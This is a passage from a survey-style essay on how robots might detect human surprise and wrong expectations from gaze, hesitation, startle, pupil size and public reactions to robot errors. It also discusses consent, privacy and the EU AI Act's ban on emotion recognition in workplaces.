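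*Stationary entropy* measures how widely the looks are spread, regardless of their order. It is 1 bit if the mechanic divides the looks equally between two areas and 1.58 bits for three.

### A frozen arm and a misplaced piece

In *Gazing at Failure*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2025) used these measures in an experiment with 27 people. Each person wore eye-tracking glasses and solved four tangram puzzles with Tiago, a mobile robot with an arm. The robot placed four pieces of each puzzle and the person placed three.

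The robot failed once per puzzle. In two puzzles, it froze for 15 seconds with a piece in its gripper. In the other two, it put a piece in the wrong place, waited five seconds, then moved it to the right place. The robot apologized to about half the participants after each failure, but the apologies made little difference to their gaze.

People made more gaze shifts during both kinds of failure than during normal placements. This is weaker evidence of a reaction to the failures than it would be if the turns were equally long, because the researchers counted shifts over the robot's whole turn, and the failures made that turn 15 to 16.5 seconds longer. Someone who shifts their gaze once a second would make 15 extra shifts during a freeze without behaving any differently.

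The difference between the two failures is more convincing. People looked toward the robot's face and torso more often during freezes than during wrong placements, even though wrong placements took slightly longer. They also spent a larger share of the time looking there. In one of the two groups, people looking away from the gripper looked next at the robot's body 27% of the time during freezes, compared with 12% during normal placements and 10% during wrong ones.

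Transition entropy was highest during normal placements and lowest during wrong ones, probably because people looked back and forth between the gripper and the puzzle when a placement was wrong. Freezes also lowered transition entropy, so a low value alone wouldn't identify a wrong placement. Stationary entropy distinguished the two failures better because people spread their looks more widely during freezes.

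People also shifted their gaze to the place where the piece belonged, about 15 times on average during a wrong placement and about three times during a freeze. These looks suggest what the person expected instead. In the tangram task that expectation was normally right, whereas a mechanic who glanced at the aisle would be expecting the wrong route.

These anticipatory looks became less common as the session went on. People spent 47% of the first puzzle looking at the place where the robot's next piece belonged, but only 22% of the fourth. The researchers suggest that people became less engaged. People may also have learned that the robot would correct itself, in which case the decline reflects a change in their mental model.

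### Accuracy with and without a known onset

A second paper, *Real-Time Detection of Robot Failures Using Gaze Dynamics in Collaborative Tasks* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2025), trained classifiers on the gaze of the 26 people with usable recordings and tested each classifier on a person whose data it hadn't seen. Given the first five seconds of gaze data after a failure began, the classifiers were about 90% accurate for freezes and 80% for wrong placements.

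Each person had 12 normal placements and two failures of each kind. If the researchers kept these proportions in the test, a classifier that never reported a failure would have been right 86% of the time, which is higher than the 80% accuracy. However, the classifiers detected about 94% of freezes and 90% of wrong placements. Together, these figures imply false-alarm rates of about 11% and 22%, and balanced accuracies of about 92% and 84%.

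The researchers then removed the information about onset and had the classifier judge a sliding window of 3, 5 or 10 seconds once a second. Accuracy fell to about 60% at best, achieved by a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. A support vector machine caught the most failures but was right less than half the time overall, so it must have raised many false alarms.

Even the random forest would be hard to use. If it wrongly flagged 40% of ordinary windows, it would raise about 24 false alarms a minute. Decoders of brain responses also lose accuracy when the onset is unknown, but here the training and testing method probably made the drop larger.

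The classifiers were trained on averages over whole periods. During a normal placement, a person may look at the loose piece, then the gripper, then the puzzle, and the average covers all three. A five-second window may cover only one of them and look nothing like the normal placements in the training data. The first test avoided this problem because the researchers shortened the failures but not the normal placements.

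That also gave the classifiers an easier way to tell failures from normal recordings. The normal recordings included the robot reaching for a piece, while the failures began after it had picked one up. A classifier could therefore have learned what people look at during different stages of the robot's movement, without recognizing any reaction to the failure.

Short windows also contain little data. At one gaze shift a second, a three-second window has about three shifts, far too few to estimate transition entropy. The reaction also takes time to develop. With five-second windows, detection worked best from three to eight seconds after onset for freezes, and from one to six seconds for wrong placements.

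A better detector might compare the person's gaze with normal gaze at the same stage of the robot's movement. Aronson and Admoni's proposal already allowed for this, and it should be practical because a robot tracks the position of its own arm. Gaze is needed more for detecting wrong placements than for detecting stops. A robot's own sensors can usually detect that its arm has stopped, but if it has chosen the wrong place, the person's gaze may be the only sign of the error.

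Eye-tracking glasses would be a nuisance in many jobs, and ordinary cameras are less reliable. *Gaze-Aware Task Progression Detection Framework for Human-Robot Interaction Using RGB Cameras* (2026) describes a system that moved to the next page of a task when a person's gaze indicated that they were ready. It worked less than half the time for four of 17 people. Eyeglasses and reflected sunlight interfered with the tracking, and three people rarely looked back at the robot's face.

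### Hesitation

When a person's hand stops halfway to a part, the pause may be a reaction to the robot and might give the robot information about the person. Engineers also design *hesitation gestures* for robots, which give people information about the robot. *Dance2Hesitate* (2026) describes how AJung Moon and colleagues recorded people reaching for the same object at the same time, then used the way their hands slowed down to design movements for a robot arm. People can recognize such a gesture as hesitation, and other researchers use similar movements to express a robot's uncertainty.

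*Hesitation time* is how long a person waits before reaching for a goal. In *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Pandya, Wang and colleagues (2023) used it to compare three virtual robots. In their game, 21 people collected diamonds alongside a robot, steering an on-screen figure by moving their hands in front of a camera. The *naive* robot went to the nearest diamond. The *reactive* robot guessed which diamond the person wanted and chose another. The *proactive* robot predicted how its own choice would affect the person's, and took the lead when the person seemed undecided.

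| Robot | Average hesitation time | Diamonds collected by the team | Share of people who ranked it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.95 s | 18.9 | 19% |
| Reactive | 1.20 s | 15.2 | 33% |
| Proactive | 0.87 s | 17.1 | 47% |

People hesitated significantly longer with the reactive robot than with either of the others. They hesitated little with the naive robot, even though it ignored their wishes and they said it often made them change their minds. The researchers think this was because people could easily predict what it would do. Hesitation time may therefore reflect how well people can predict a robot, but it is a poor measure of whether they like what it does.

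Pandya and colleagues interpreted hesitation as the mental effort of choosing a goal, and they didn't measure surprise. Some of the extra delay with the reactive robot may have been people waiting to see what it would do. The robot needed time to infer a person's goal, and a person who was waiting would have given it little evidence of that goal.

The proactive robot also had to detect indecision during the game. For each diamond, it estimated how closely the person's movements matched an efficient path to it. If they matched none of the paths well, the robot classified the person as undecided. But it would also have classified someone as undecided if they had stopped to answer a question or were aiming for something else. The researchers didn't report checking these classifications against what people said they were doing.

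#### What a pause can mean

Suppose the mechanic reaches for a bolt and stops as the robot's arm swings past. The movement may have surprised them, but they may also have forgotten which bolt comes next or heard someone call. Or they may have expected the arm and waited for it to pass, in which case the pause is a sign that their model of the robot is accurate.

Difficulty with the task can cause very long pauses. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025), 20 people showed signs of needing help for 28% of their time on a construction task. On average, they took 2.1 minutes to ask for help after realizing they needed it, and two never asked. A robot that interpreted every pause as surprise would often have been wrong.

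People also work at different speeds. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), which concerns people using computers rather than robots, notes that a 15-second mouse pause may be a sign of struggle in one person but normal for another. A detector would probably need to know each person's usual pace.

#### Attempts to detect hesitation directly

Few studies have tried to decode human hesitation around robots. *A Vision-Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues for Interpretable Cognitive Workload* (Xiong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) came closest. Ten people assembled a gearbox with a robot arm while a depth camera tracked their hands. The software counted a pause as hesitation if the hands stayed slow for long enough while the person was working with the robot. It divided the total length of these pauses by the length of the episode, so six seconds of pauses in a 30-second handover would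 give a score of 0.2.

Xiong and colleagues treat this score as one of five indicators of mental workload. The combined measure was significantly related to heart activity in seven of the nine people with complete data. Some detected pauses also coincided with changes in physiological activity. But heart activity can change with effort, worry or surprise, so this overlap can't establish why anyone paused.

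In *Towards Automated Hesitation Detection During Support-System Enhanced Industrial Assembly*, Joundi, Durnez and colleagues counted how often 27 people looked back at their instructions during assembly in virtual reality. A robot arm always handed them the next part, but it didn't always show them where the part went or how to turn it. People looked at the instructions more when the robot gave them less help. However, the number of looks correlated only weakly with how easy people found each step (−0.22, or about 5% of the variation). People also have good reason to check the instructions when the robot leaves out information, whether or not they are hesitating.

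Neither study asked people why they paused or what they had expected the robot to do. No published study appears to have identified surprise at a robot from hesitation alone. Researchers could start by independently varying how surprising the robot's behavior is and how difficult the task is. If a classifier could then distinguish pauses caused by surprise from pauses caused by difficulty in people it wasn't trained on, hesitation would be much better evidence of what a person expected.

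### Startle movements near a robot arm

A startled person may blink, jerk their shoulders or freeze. This can be dangerous near a robot, because a jerk could put a hand in the robot's path. In *Expectable Motion Unit*, Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021) studied these involuntary movements in 29 people who answered a quiz on a tablet while a robot arm moved nearby. The arm approached several times and stopped between 0 and 25 centimeters from the tablet. It moved at 0.25 meters per second in some trials and at 0.55 to 1 meters per second in others.

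Two coders looked for startle and surprise in videos of the participants. They noted sudden movements and expressions such as raised eyebrows and widened eyes. They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

Participants reacted far more often to the arm's first approach than to any later one. They knew that the arm was moving but had no reason to expect it to come toward them until it had done so once. This is good evidence that expectation affects startle, although people may also have become used to the arm.

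The researchers left out the first approach and used the rest to estimate the probability of a reaction at each combination of speed and distance. From this they derived a speed limit intended to keep that probability below 15%. The limit was about 0.4 meters per second at 25 centimeters and 0.03 meters per second at the tablet's edge.

They then tested the limit with 11 new people. Reactions occurred in at most 5% of approaches that stopped at least 15 centimeters away, and in 13% at 10 centimeters. At 5 centimeters, one coder found reactions in 19% and the other in 14%. At the tablet's edge, the figures were 25% and 50%, although the arm was barely moving by then. The test had no comparison group with a faster robot, so it can't show how many reactions the limit prevented.

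The result at the edge suggests that slow movement isn't enough to prevent startle when an arm comes within a few centimeters of someone's fingers. People may have found it too close even if they had expected it to come. Startle can therefore suggest that a person didn't expect the arm at that place and moment, but it gives little evidence of what they think the robot can do or is trying to do. A warning sound might prevent startle without explaining the robot's plan.

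Surprise can also build up slowly. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes an incident in which a robot arm replayed a movement recorded on an arm with more space around it. Over about 40 seconds, the people nearby exchanged glances, drew in their arms and made worried noises before someone pressed the emergency button. A detector of sudden jerks would probably have missed these early signs, though a single incident can't show how reliable such signs are.

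### Pupil size

Pupils respond slowly to surprise. *Statistical learning attenuates visual activity only for attended stimuli* found that pupils began to widen more for unexpected images than for expected ones after about 0.6 seconds, and the difference was statistically significant between 1.5 and 2.8 seconds. There was no significant difference when people were attending to something else, so a mechanic absorbed in the engine might show no pupil response to the detour.

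Pupil size may reflect how much a person learns from an event as well as how unlikely it seemed. Colizoli, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2026), in *Pupil dilation offers a time-window on prediction error*, tested this idea using *information gain*, which measures how far a person's beliefs change:

information gain = Σ P(after) × log₂ [P(after) / P(before)]

The sum runs over everything the person considers possible. If the detour raises the mechanic's belief that the robot works in some unfamiliar way from 5% to 34%, the information gain is about 0.6 bits. A mechanic who is certain that the robot picks its routes at random might also be surprised by an unusual route, but would learn nothing from it, so the gain would be zero. If pupils reflected information gain reliably, they would be a more direct sign of a changing mental model than most reactions.

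Colizoli and colleagues measured people's pupils after they learned whether their answers in two learning tasks were right. Information gain explained a significant part of the pupil response soon after the feedback in both tasks, but whether pupils widened or narrowed as information gain increased depended on the task. Using this signal in a robot would require knowing which direction to expect, and nobody has established this for people watching robots.

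Light is a more basic problem because pupils narrow when it is bright, as *A Recurrent Neural Network for Attenuating Non-cognitive Components of Pupil Dynamics* explains. This can hide their response to thought or be mistaken for it. If the mechanic glanced from a dark engine to a bright aisle, the light would narrow the pupils just when surprise should widen them. Researchers can keep the light constant in a laboratory but not in a workshop.

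Mental effort also widens the pupils. *Trust and Cognitive Load During Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) cites experiments from the 1960s in which people's pupils grew as they held more digits in memory or worked on harder problems. It also uses pupil size to measure the effort of interacting with a robot. A robot that used pupil size to measure surprise could easily confuse the effort of a difficult repair with surprise at an unexpected route.

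Experiments with industrial robots have not separated these causes. *Pupillometry for Measuring User Response to Movement of an Industrial Robot* (Hostettler, Bektas and Mayer, 2023) found that people's pupils widened when a robot arm moved faster, and interpreted this as a sign of higher workload. In *CALM* (2026), an arm approached people, and their pupil size differed far more between two spatial arrangements than between four configurations of the arm. The researchers cautioned that their measurements didn't show when a response began.

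Pupil responses also change with experience. *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (2024) reports an apparent effect of familiarity within 10 to 20 minutes of working with a robot. Participants' ratings of their workload did not predict their pupil size. They may have learned what to expect from the robot or just relaxed, and pupil size alone can't distinguish between the two.

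## Reactions to robots in public places

People in a laboratory usually watch the robot because the researchers have asked them to. In a hallway or a plaza, people can check their phones, talk to friends or leave, and they may laugh at something unrelated to the robot. For *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) put a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks to find out how people react to robot errors under these conditions.

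### A coffee robot in a hallway

Customers ordered on a touch screen. The robot arm put a capsule and a cup into a coffee machine, pressed the button and delivered the drink. It didn't speak, and the researchers stayed away except to restock. They had programmed the arm to make occasional mistakes, such as leaving out the capsule, and then to correct them so that customers got their coffee. It also made unplanned mistakes, which it couldn't correct by itself.

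Forty-nine people took part in 39 interactions, 26 with one person and 13 with groups of two to seven. The robot made 43 errors, and people reacted to 42 of them (97.67%). But they were waiting for drinks they had ordered, so they had a reason to watch. The data exclude at least eight encounters in which someone approached the robot without ordering.

Reactions began an average of 18.81 seconds after the error became recognizable, compared with half a second when a robot arm dropped a box of pasta in the laboratory. The standard deviation was 36.56 seconds, almost twice the average, so a few very slow reactions must have raised the average. The typical delay was probably much shorter. Some customers may have been looking at their phones, and others may have noticed a missing capsule only when they got a cup of hot water. Long delays would make it harder for a robot to work out which of its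 actions caused the reaction.

### Which reactions distinguish errors

Two researchers coded people's behavior from the recordings, both during errors and in the rest of each interaction:

| Behavior | Share of 43 errors | Share of 39 interactions, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |
| Laughing | 35% | 33% |
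| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Looking away | 23% | 56% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Freezing | 14% | 0% |
| Recording the robot | 7% | 44% |

A smile may be fairly good evidence that something has just happened, even though smiling is about equally common in the two columns. The left column counts errors, and the right column counts whole interactions. The average initial reaction to an error lasted 9.48 seconds, whereas the average interaction lasted 5.43 minutes. If brief smiles came at random moments, a smile in 62% of interactions would mean one in only about 3% of stretches as short as a reaction. The true figure is probably higher because real smiles come in clusters. A smile also doesn't show what happened, since customers smiled at their friends, passersby and phones too.

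Grimaces and shocked expressions are more specific to errors, but a detector that relied on grimaces would miss almost four in five errors. The 0% rate of grimaces at other times comes from only 39 interactions, so the true share could be as high as about 7%. The coders also knew which moments contained errors, which may have affected what they counted as a grimace.

Physically helping the robot was the most common of the behaviors that occurred only during errors, partly because a working robot seldom needs help. Helping can also show what the person expected. For example, a customer who fetches a cup for the machine evidently thinks one should be there.

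### Correct behavior that looks wrong

Some customers treated three of the robot's deliberate actions as errors. It gripped cups tightly to hold them securely, pulled hard on the capsule dispenser, and took two cups at a time so that the drink wouldn't be too hot to hold. A customer who expects one cup may think the second is a mistake. As with the workshop detour, the robot should keep using the extra cup and explain why.

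Whether these actions count as errors depends on the definition. Stiber and colleagues define a robot error as a mismatch between the robot's actions and the user's mental model, which would include the extra cup, yet they say these three actions were not errors. Bremers and colleagues likewise let the people involved judge whether an action succeeded. Taken literally, neither definition allows for the robot to be right and the customer mistaken. The coffee study doesn't compare reactions to puzzling but correct actions with reactions to real failures, though that comparison would be useful.

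Customers' attempts to help caused some of the 43 errors. The robot couldn't recognize the help, and the customers didn't realize they had done something wrong, so they blamed the robot. They were reacting to a real failure, but it came from their own mistaken belief about what the robot could detect.

*Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Fischer and Ju, 2025) describes similar misunderstandings in a New York plaza, where hidden operators drove two wheeled trash barrels among the café tables. When one barrel got stuck, the other bumped it to free it, and a girl asked whether they were fighting. Another girl threw something into a barrel and, when a technical problem slowed its response, thought it didn't want her trash. People who asked a barrel a question sometimes took its wobbling on uneven ground for a yes. These misinterpretations were clear from what people said, whereas their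 faces alone would probably have shown only that they were puzzled or amused.

### Repeated errors, and errors that don't recur

The coffee robot failed to recover immediately from 22 of its errors. Fourteen of these led to further reactions, and in nine cases the later reactions were more explicit. In one interaction, the robot dropped a capsule, made the motions of inserting it anyway, and brewed plain water. A customer first said "Oh no" and then said that the machine wouldn't brew without a capsule. The later reaction is more useful for working out what the person believes, but it may come too late to fix the drink.

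The robot made more than one error in each of 13 interactions. People physically helped it in nine of these. In six they lost interest and, for example, looked at their phones or walked away, and in seven they made negative remarks. One person was waiting for the robot to pick something up and drop it. If it had, any reaction would have been to a failure the person had predicted.

Seven people came back to the robot. Three of them reacted when an earlier error didn't happen again. One said "oh it worked this time", and another leaned in, smiled and gave a thumbs up. People also reacted this way within orders for several coffees, when the robot made a mistake on the first cup but not on the next.

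Like the relief some people showed in the pipe-sorting experiment, these reactions suggest that the person had come to expect a failure. To interpret them, the robot would have to remember which errors the person had seen, since a successful grasp would mean little to a newcomer. Three of the seven people reacted this way, but the sample is too small to estimate how common such reactions are, especially as some of the seven may never have seen an error.

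Two people can also react differently to the same breakdown because one has seen it before. In *Faulty Coffees* (2026), a study of another robot barista, staff described how they coped when the robot stopped working. One had learned to reset it by flicking a button at the back. Another, who was setting it up for the first time, had no idea what to do.

### Getting used to a robot

Returning customers also paid the coffee robot less attention. Five of the seven stopped filming it, and three walked away, looked at their phones or read the consent form while it worked. They may have trusted it to finish, or they may have lost interest.

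*Longitudinal Evolution of Coachees' Behavioural Responses to Interaction Ruptures* (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, 2023) followed more people over a longer period. It analyzed 23 employees of a technology company who each had a ten-minute well-being coaching session with a robot once a week for four weeks. The robots followed a script and could detect when the person stopped speaking, but nothing else. The researchers defined an *interaction rupture* as a period when the robot made a mistake, such as interrupting, or when the person looked awkward, or both.

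The median share of a session taken up by ruptures fell from 20% in week 1 to 7% in week 4. The robot's mistakes fell from 16% to 6%, and awkwardness fell from 14% to 3%. Because people had fewer mistakes to react to, the drop in awkwardness may not mean that they got used to them.

The script was fixed, so the robots can't have learned to make fewer mistakes. People may have learned to avoid pauses that a robot would take for the end of an answer. If so, the drop in mistakes is a sign that their mental models had improved. In a later study at the same company, one participant said she had adjusted the way she spoke.

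Fewer reactions can also mean that a person has given up on the robot. One employee didn't answer its questions in weeks 3 and 4, and another became less willing to confide in it after it interrupted. The researchers thought that laughter was more often a sign of discomfort than of enjoyment, so less laughter could mean that people were more comfortable. Only one member of the team labelled the videos, so there is no way to check whether another person would have recognized awkwardness in the same moments.

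*ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, 2024) released data from 23 employees in this workplace project. The recordings contain about 112 minutes of robot mistakes and 118 minutes of awkwardness, but judging by the totals, these overlapped for only about 39 minutes. People therefore looked awkward for only about a third of the time the robot was making mistakes, and about two thirds of the awkwardness came at other times. Some of that was probably a delayed reaction to a mistake that had just ended, and some may have come simply from talking to a robot about gratitude.

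The organizers' own detectors had a balanced accuracy of 54% for mistakes and 57% for awkwardness, only slightly better than chance.

The coaching researchers tried a live detector, which the coffee robot lacked, in their later study, *VITA* (2023). Seventeen employees had four weekly sessions with a robot that used ChatGPT to respond to them. The detector found no ruptures, although some participants complained of interruptions and long waits. When the researchers checked five video clips, they found an average of three ruptures per session, each lasting about three seconds. If those clips were typical, the detector missed about 200 ruptures over the study. Ruptures in the earlier study had been longer and more frequent, and the researchers acknowledge that the detector may not have adapted to the new setting.

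### What groups add

Groups talked about the coffee robot's errors far more than lone customers did. For 22 of the 23 errors that groups saw (95.65%), someone went beyond remarking that an error had occurred, for example by describing what had gone wrong or suggesting a cause. Lone customers did this for only three of 20 errors (15%). They may have had just as many opinions about what went wrong and not voiced them because they had no one to talk to.

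Some of these remarks directly showed what a person had expected. When the robot picked up the capsule before the cup, one customer said they didn't trust it because they wanted to put the cup on first. A robot could compare that remark with its own plan and find the step where they differ.

Groups also volunteered information about the robot or its task at 14 times the rate of lone customers (2.81 sentences a minute compared with 0.20), and made irrelevant remarks at about 42 times the rate (4.18 compared with 0.10). A robot would have to tell relevant remarks from irrelevant ones, and in nine of the 39 interactions at least some of the speech wasn't in English.

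Stiber and colleagues suggest that robots could give more weight to reactions shared by several members of a group, which could help filter out unrelated reactions, such as one person laughing at a text message. But they found that one person's reaction often set off others. If three friends look startled, two of them may be reacting to the third, and a robot that treated their reactions as independent would overestimate the strength of the evidence.

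The robot also needs to identify whose expectation it has detected. *RoboCafé*, a later coffee robot from the same university, could hold a conversation and used customers' facial expressions to help decide what to say. *RoboCafé in the Open* (Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) reports that it took 148 orders from 108 customers in 12 days. It attributed everything it heard to the person who had ordered, so it could easily mistake a friend's remark for the customer's. It also relied on typed email addresses to recognize returning customers, but these proved unreliable, and the researchers had to identify people from video afterward. A robot needs a better way to recognize people if it is to keep track of what each of them has learned about it.

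### People who don't react

In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a robot that looked like a delivery vehicle stop at a leafy puddle on a university campus, as if unsure whether to continue. Passersby could look through a pair of lenses to see what was confusing it. Over 15.5 hours, individuals or groups helped it 29 times. The researchers' estimates of foot traffic imply that about 13,000 people passed by, and most didn't seem to notice the robot.

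The researchers interviewed 21 people who had looked at the robot and moved on. Nine hadn't realized it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine understood that it was in difficulty but did nothing, some because it was someone else's property or because they felt unqualified to help. A camera would have recorded much the same behavior from people who misunderstood the robot as from people who understood it well.

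People who did help were often surprised when the robot started moving again. Some exclaimed that it understood them, which they had apparently not expected. But a hidden operator was driving the robot, so the experience gave them a false idea of its abilities. Detecting their delight would give a robot no evidence of this mistake.

Interviews can reveal what video leaves out, but they are hard to get in public. Few of the coffee robot's customers answered an emailed survey, so most of what is known about their beliefs comes from remarks they happened to make. Bu and colleagues combined 20 hours of close-up video with interviews of 65 individuals or groups. They found that video mostly shows what people do as a result of trying to understand a robot, such as hugging or kicking it, without showing their reasoning. One man followed a robotic trash barrel around the plaza, asked passersby who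 was responsible for it, and then pulled it to the ground. The researchers assumed from his language and behavior that he associated it with surveillance.

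## Consent and privacy when reactions are involuntary

People can agree to wear electrodes or work in front of a camera, but they can't choose how they react. In the Furhat experiment, people often noticed a mistake without showing it, some perhaps out of politeness. People can still hide a reaction from a robot that reads faces, but they would lose that option with a robot that could reliably decode brain responses, because those responses come within about half a second, whether or not the person wants them to.

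People may also not know what a robot can infer from a recording. A mechanic might agree to wear an EEG cap so that the robot can detect its own mistakes. The same recording could help the robot estimate which movements the mechanic prefers, or how little the mechanic knows about the robot's arm.

### What a person agrees to

Consenting to a recording is different from consenting to inferences drawn from it. A mechanic may accept a camera that stores video for accident investigations but object to software that uses the video to estimate how often they are confused. Consent to inference should cover what the software infers, who sees the results, and the possibility of mistakes, since the mechanic may have to bear the consequences of a wrong inference.

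Training a detector or a robot on someone's reactions needs separate agreement. The researchers in the simulated taxi experiment didn't mention that a machine might learn from participants' faces. Withholding this can be scientifically useful, because people who know may start posing expressions for the machine. Researchers can explain the purpose afterward and let people withdraw before training begins. Later withdrawal is harder to honor, because deleting a video doesn't remove what a neural network has already learned from it, and the researchers might have to train the network again.

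Reuse of recordings is the hardest thing to describe in advance. The Korea University robot arm, for example, learned from EEG recorded for another experiment. People can give broad permission for future research, but they can't foresee every robot that might learn from their recordings. A company that reused workers' recordings to assess their performance would go well beyond research use, even if it recorded nothing new.

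### What else the recordings can reveal

Video can identify people. Stiber and colleagues recognized the coffee robot's returning customers from their recordings and email addresses. EEG can too, under the right conditions. In *CEREBRE* (2016), Ruiz-Blondet, Jin and Laszlo showed 50 people images chosen to produce distinctive brain responses, and identified all of them from their averaged responses. A robot that records single reactions during ordinary work would have much poorer data, but removing the mechanic's name from an EEG file doesn't guarantee anonymity.

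The error response contains some information about health. Gehring, Himle and Nisenson (2000), in *Action-Monitoring Dysfunction in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, found a larger error-related negativity in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder than in a comparison group. Because this was a difference between the averages of small groups, it can't be used to diagnose an individual worker. The more realistic danger is that an employer would try to diagnose workers anyway, or would treat a weak response as a sign of a medical problem.

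The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe a system that detects drowsy drivers from their posture, facial expressions, eye closures and gaze, and another that uses the same four measurements to detect excitement, anger and frustration in people playing games. A camera installed to detect surprise could therefore be turned into a fatigue monitor by changing its software.

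The evidence is weakest for attitudes to an employer. The closest evidence comes from *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2012), in which Martinovic, Davies and colleagues used a consumer EEG headset to record people as they viewed images related to private information, such as banks and places. They looked for the P300 that a familiar image tends to produce, which reduced their uncertainty about the private information by roughly 15–40% compared with random guessing. An employer could in principle test workers' responses to a trade union's logo, but recognizing a logo doesn't mean supporting the union. A microphone is probably a greater risk, because one meant to pick up complaints about the robot may also record what workers say about their manager.

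### Helmets that workers have to wear

Chakraborti and colleagues chose factories for their 2017 system partly because the use of wearable sensors there "can be enforced". But a worker who has to wear a helmet to enter the factory would have no practical way to refuse the electrodes inside it.

Their design also included a server, the "Consciousness Cloud", that would give robots real-time access to the mental states of everyone in the workspace. A dashboard displayed stress, engagement, relaxation, excitement and interest, along with raw EEG and alerts for events such as high stress. The researchers suggested that a floor manager could use it to monitor the workspace. A robot may need to detect when its movements startle a mechanic, but this doesn't require showing the manager how interested the mechanic is in the job.

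Decoder errors would make this worse. If the decoder raised 180 false alarms an hour, the manager's screen would show a calm mechanic as startled three times a minute.

#### The case for monitoring

Chakraborti and colleagues base their proposal on at least four deaths in accidents that they attribute to misaligned intentions between robots and workers, including one at a Ford factory in Michigan in 1979 and one at a Volkswagen factory in Germany in 2015. A worker who sees a robot arm coming may have no free hand to press a stop button. If a brain response could stop the arm in time, an employer could reasonably treat the brain sensor as protective equipment, which workers already have to wear whether they like it or not.

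Current decoders aren't fast or reliable enough for this, and a worker who doesn't see the arm gives no warning. The coffee robot had a simpler safeguard. Software checked a webcam's view of the robot's working area for hands, and when it found one, it paused the robot and told the person to move their hand. This requires a camera, but the software doesn't have to infer what anyone thinks or feels.

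Involuntary reactions may be more useful for designing a safe workplace than for stopping accidents as they happen. A factory could limit the speed of all its robots using startle reactions recorded from people elsewhere, without recording its own workers. Continuous monitoring of workers would be justified only if it prevented injuries that this approach and ordinary sensors can't.

#### Whether workers can refuse

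A worker may sign a consent form because they fear losing shifts or seeming difficult. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, considered it unlikely that employees could freely refuse their employer, though it allowed for exceptions when refusal has no adverse consequences. The explanatory introduction to the EU's AI Act (Recital 44) also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education as a reason for restricting emotion recognition there.

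Workers could still negotiate through a union over what the robot records, which gives them more power than signing consent forms individually. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* state that employers who introduce permitted emotion recognition must consult workers or their representatives under EU employment law. According to the same passage, data protection law also requires consent, which is hard to reconcile with the Board's doubts about whether employees can give it.

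### The European ban at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It makes no exception for workers who agree. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left it unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026.

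The European Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, to include factories, warehouses, shops and temporary sites, and it counts contractors, trainees and volunteers as well as employees. The mechanic's workshop would qualify. The Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so the ban doesn't rule out laboratory experiments like those with Baxter.

#### Is surprise an emotion?

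*Recital 18* of the Act, as published by ai-act-law.eu, lists surprise as an emotion. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and the mere detection of obvious expressions and gestures, unless the system uses them to infer an emotion. A robot may therefore detect that the mechanic is frowning, but it may not infer from the frown that the mechanic is surprised.

An error-related potential is a less certain case, because a developer could argue that a decoder detects a failed prediction, which needn't involve any feeling. But the Commission wants "emotions" read broadly and warns against avoiding the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. Calling surprise a "prediction error" might look like the same evasion. The exclusion for obvious expressions wouldn't help the developer either, since nobody can see a brain wave without equipment.

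It is even less clear whether the ban covers inferences about a person's mental model. Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions, and a belief about the width of an aisle isn't one, but the Commission interprets the ban as covering intentions too. Taken literally, that interpretation could affect a factory robot that uses a worker's movements to predict which part they will reach for. The Commission does accept software that tracks where students look during an online exam, as long as it doesn't infer emotions. By the same reasoning, a robot that only recorded the mechanic's glance at the aisle might be lawful.

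The Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that its guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

#### Is EEG biometric data?

The Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, and its guidelines explicitly include EEG, along with eye tracking, heartbeats, voice and facial expressions. Under the AI Act, biometric data doesn't have to identify anyone. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines it more narrowly, as data that allows or confirms unique identification. An EEG recording used only to detect surprise could therefore be biometric under the AI Act but not under the GDPR. The GDPR would still apply to it as personal data, with stricter rules if it revealed something about the mechanic's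 health.

The Commission doesn't consider written text biometric, so the ban doesn't cover software that infers emotions from the content of a message. It might not cover a robot that analyzed only a transcript of the mechanic's complaints either, although the Commission doesn't discuss transcribed speech. If so, robots could still infer emotions from people's words, which tend to reveal more about what they expected than other reactions do.

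#### What the safety exception allows

The Commission limits the safety exception to protecting life and health. An employer must have an explicit need, show that no less intrusive method would work, and limit how long it uses the system and on whom. It may not use the data for other purposes. General stress monitoring doesn't qualify, but monitoring may qualify where stress or poor concentration creates a specific danger, for example around dangerous machines.

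These rules would treat parts of the 2017 system differently. Stopping an arm that was about to hit someone has a safety purpose, though the employer would have to explain why a hand detector wasn't enough. Using a worker's stress to teach the robot which colored block to leave alone has no safety purpose, and neither does letting a manager see who is interested in their work.

### Customers and passersby

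The European ban protects a café's staff but not its customers, so a coffee robot in the EU could look for surprise on a customer's face but shouldn't do the same to the barista next to it. The Commission accepts that a system aimed at other people may sometimes pick up employees too, provided the operator takes steps to avoid this and protects employees from any adverse effects.

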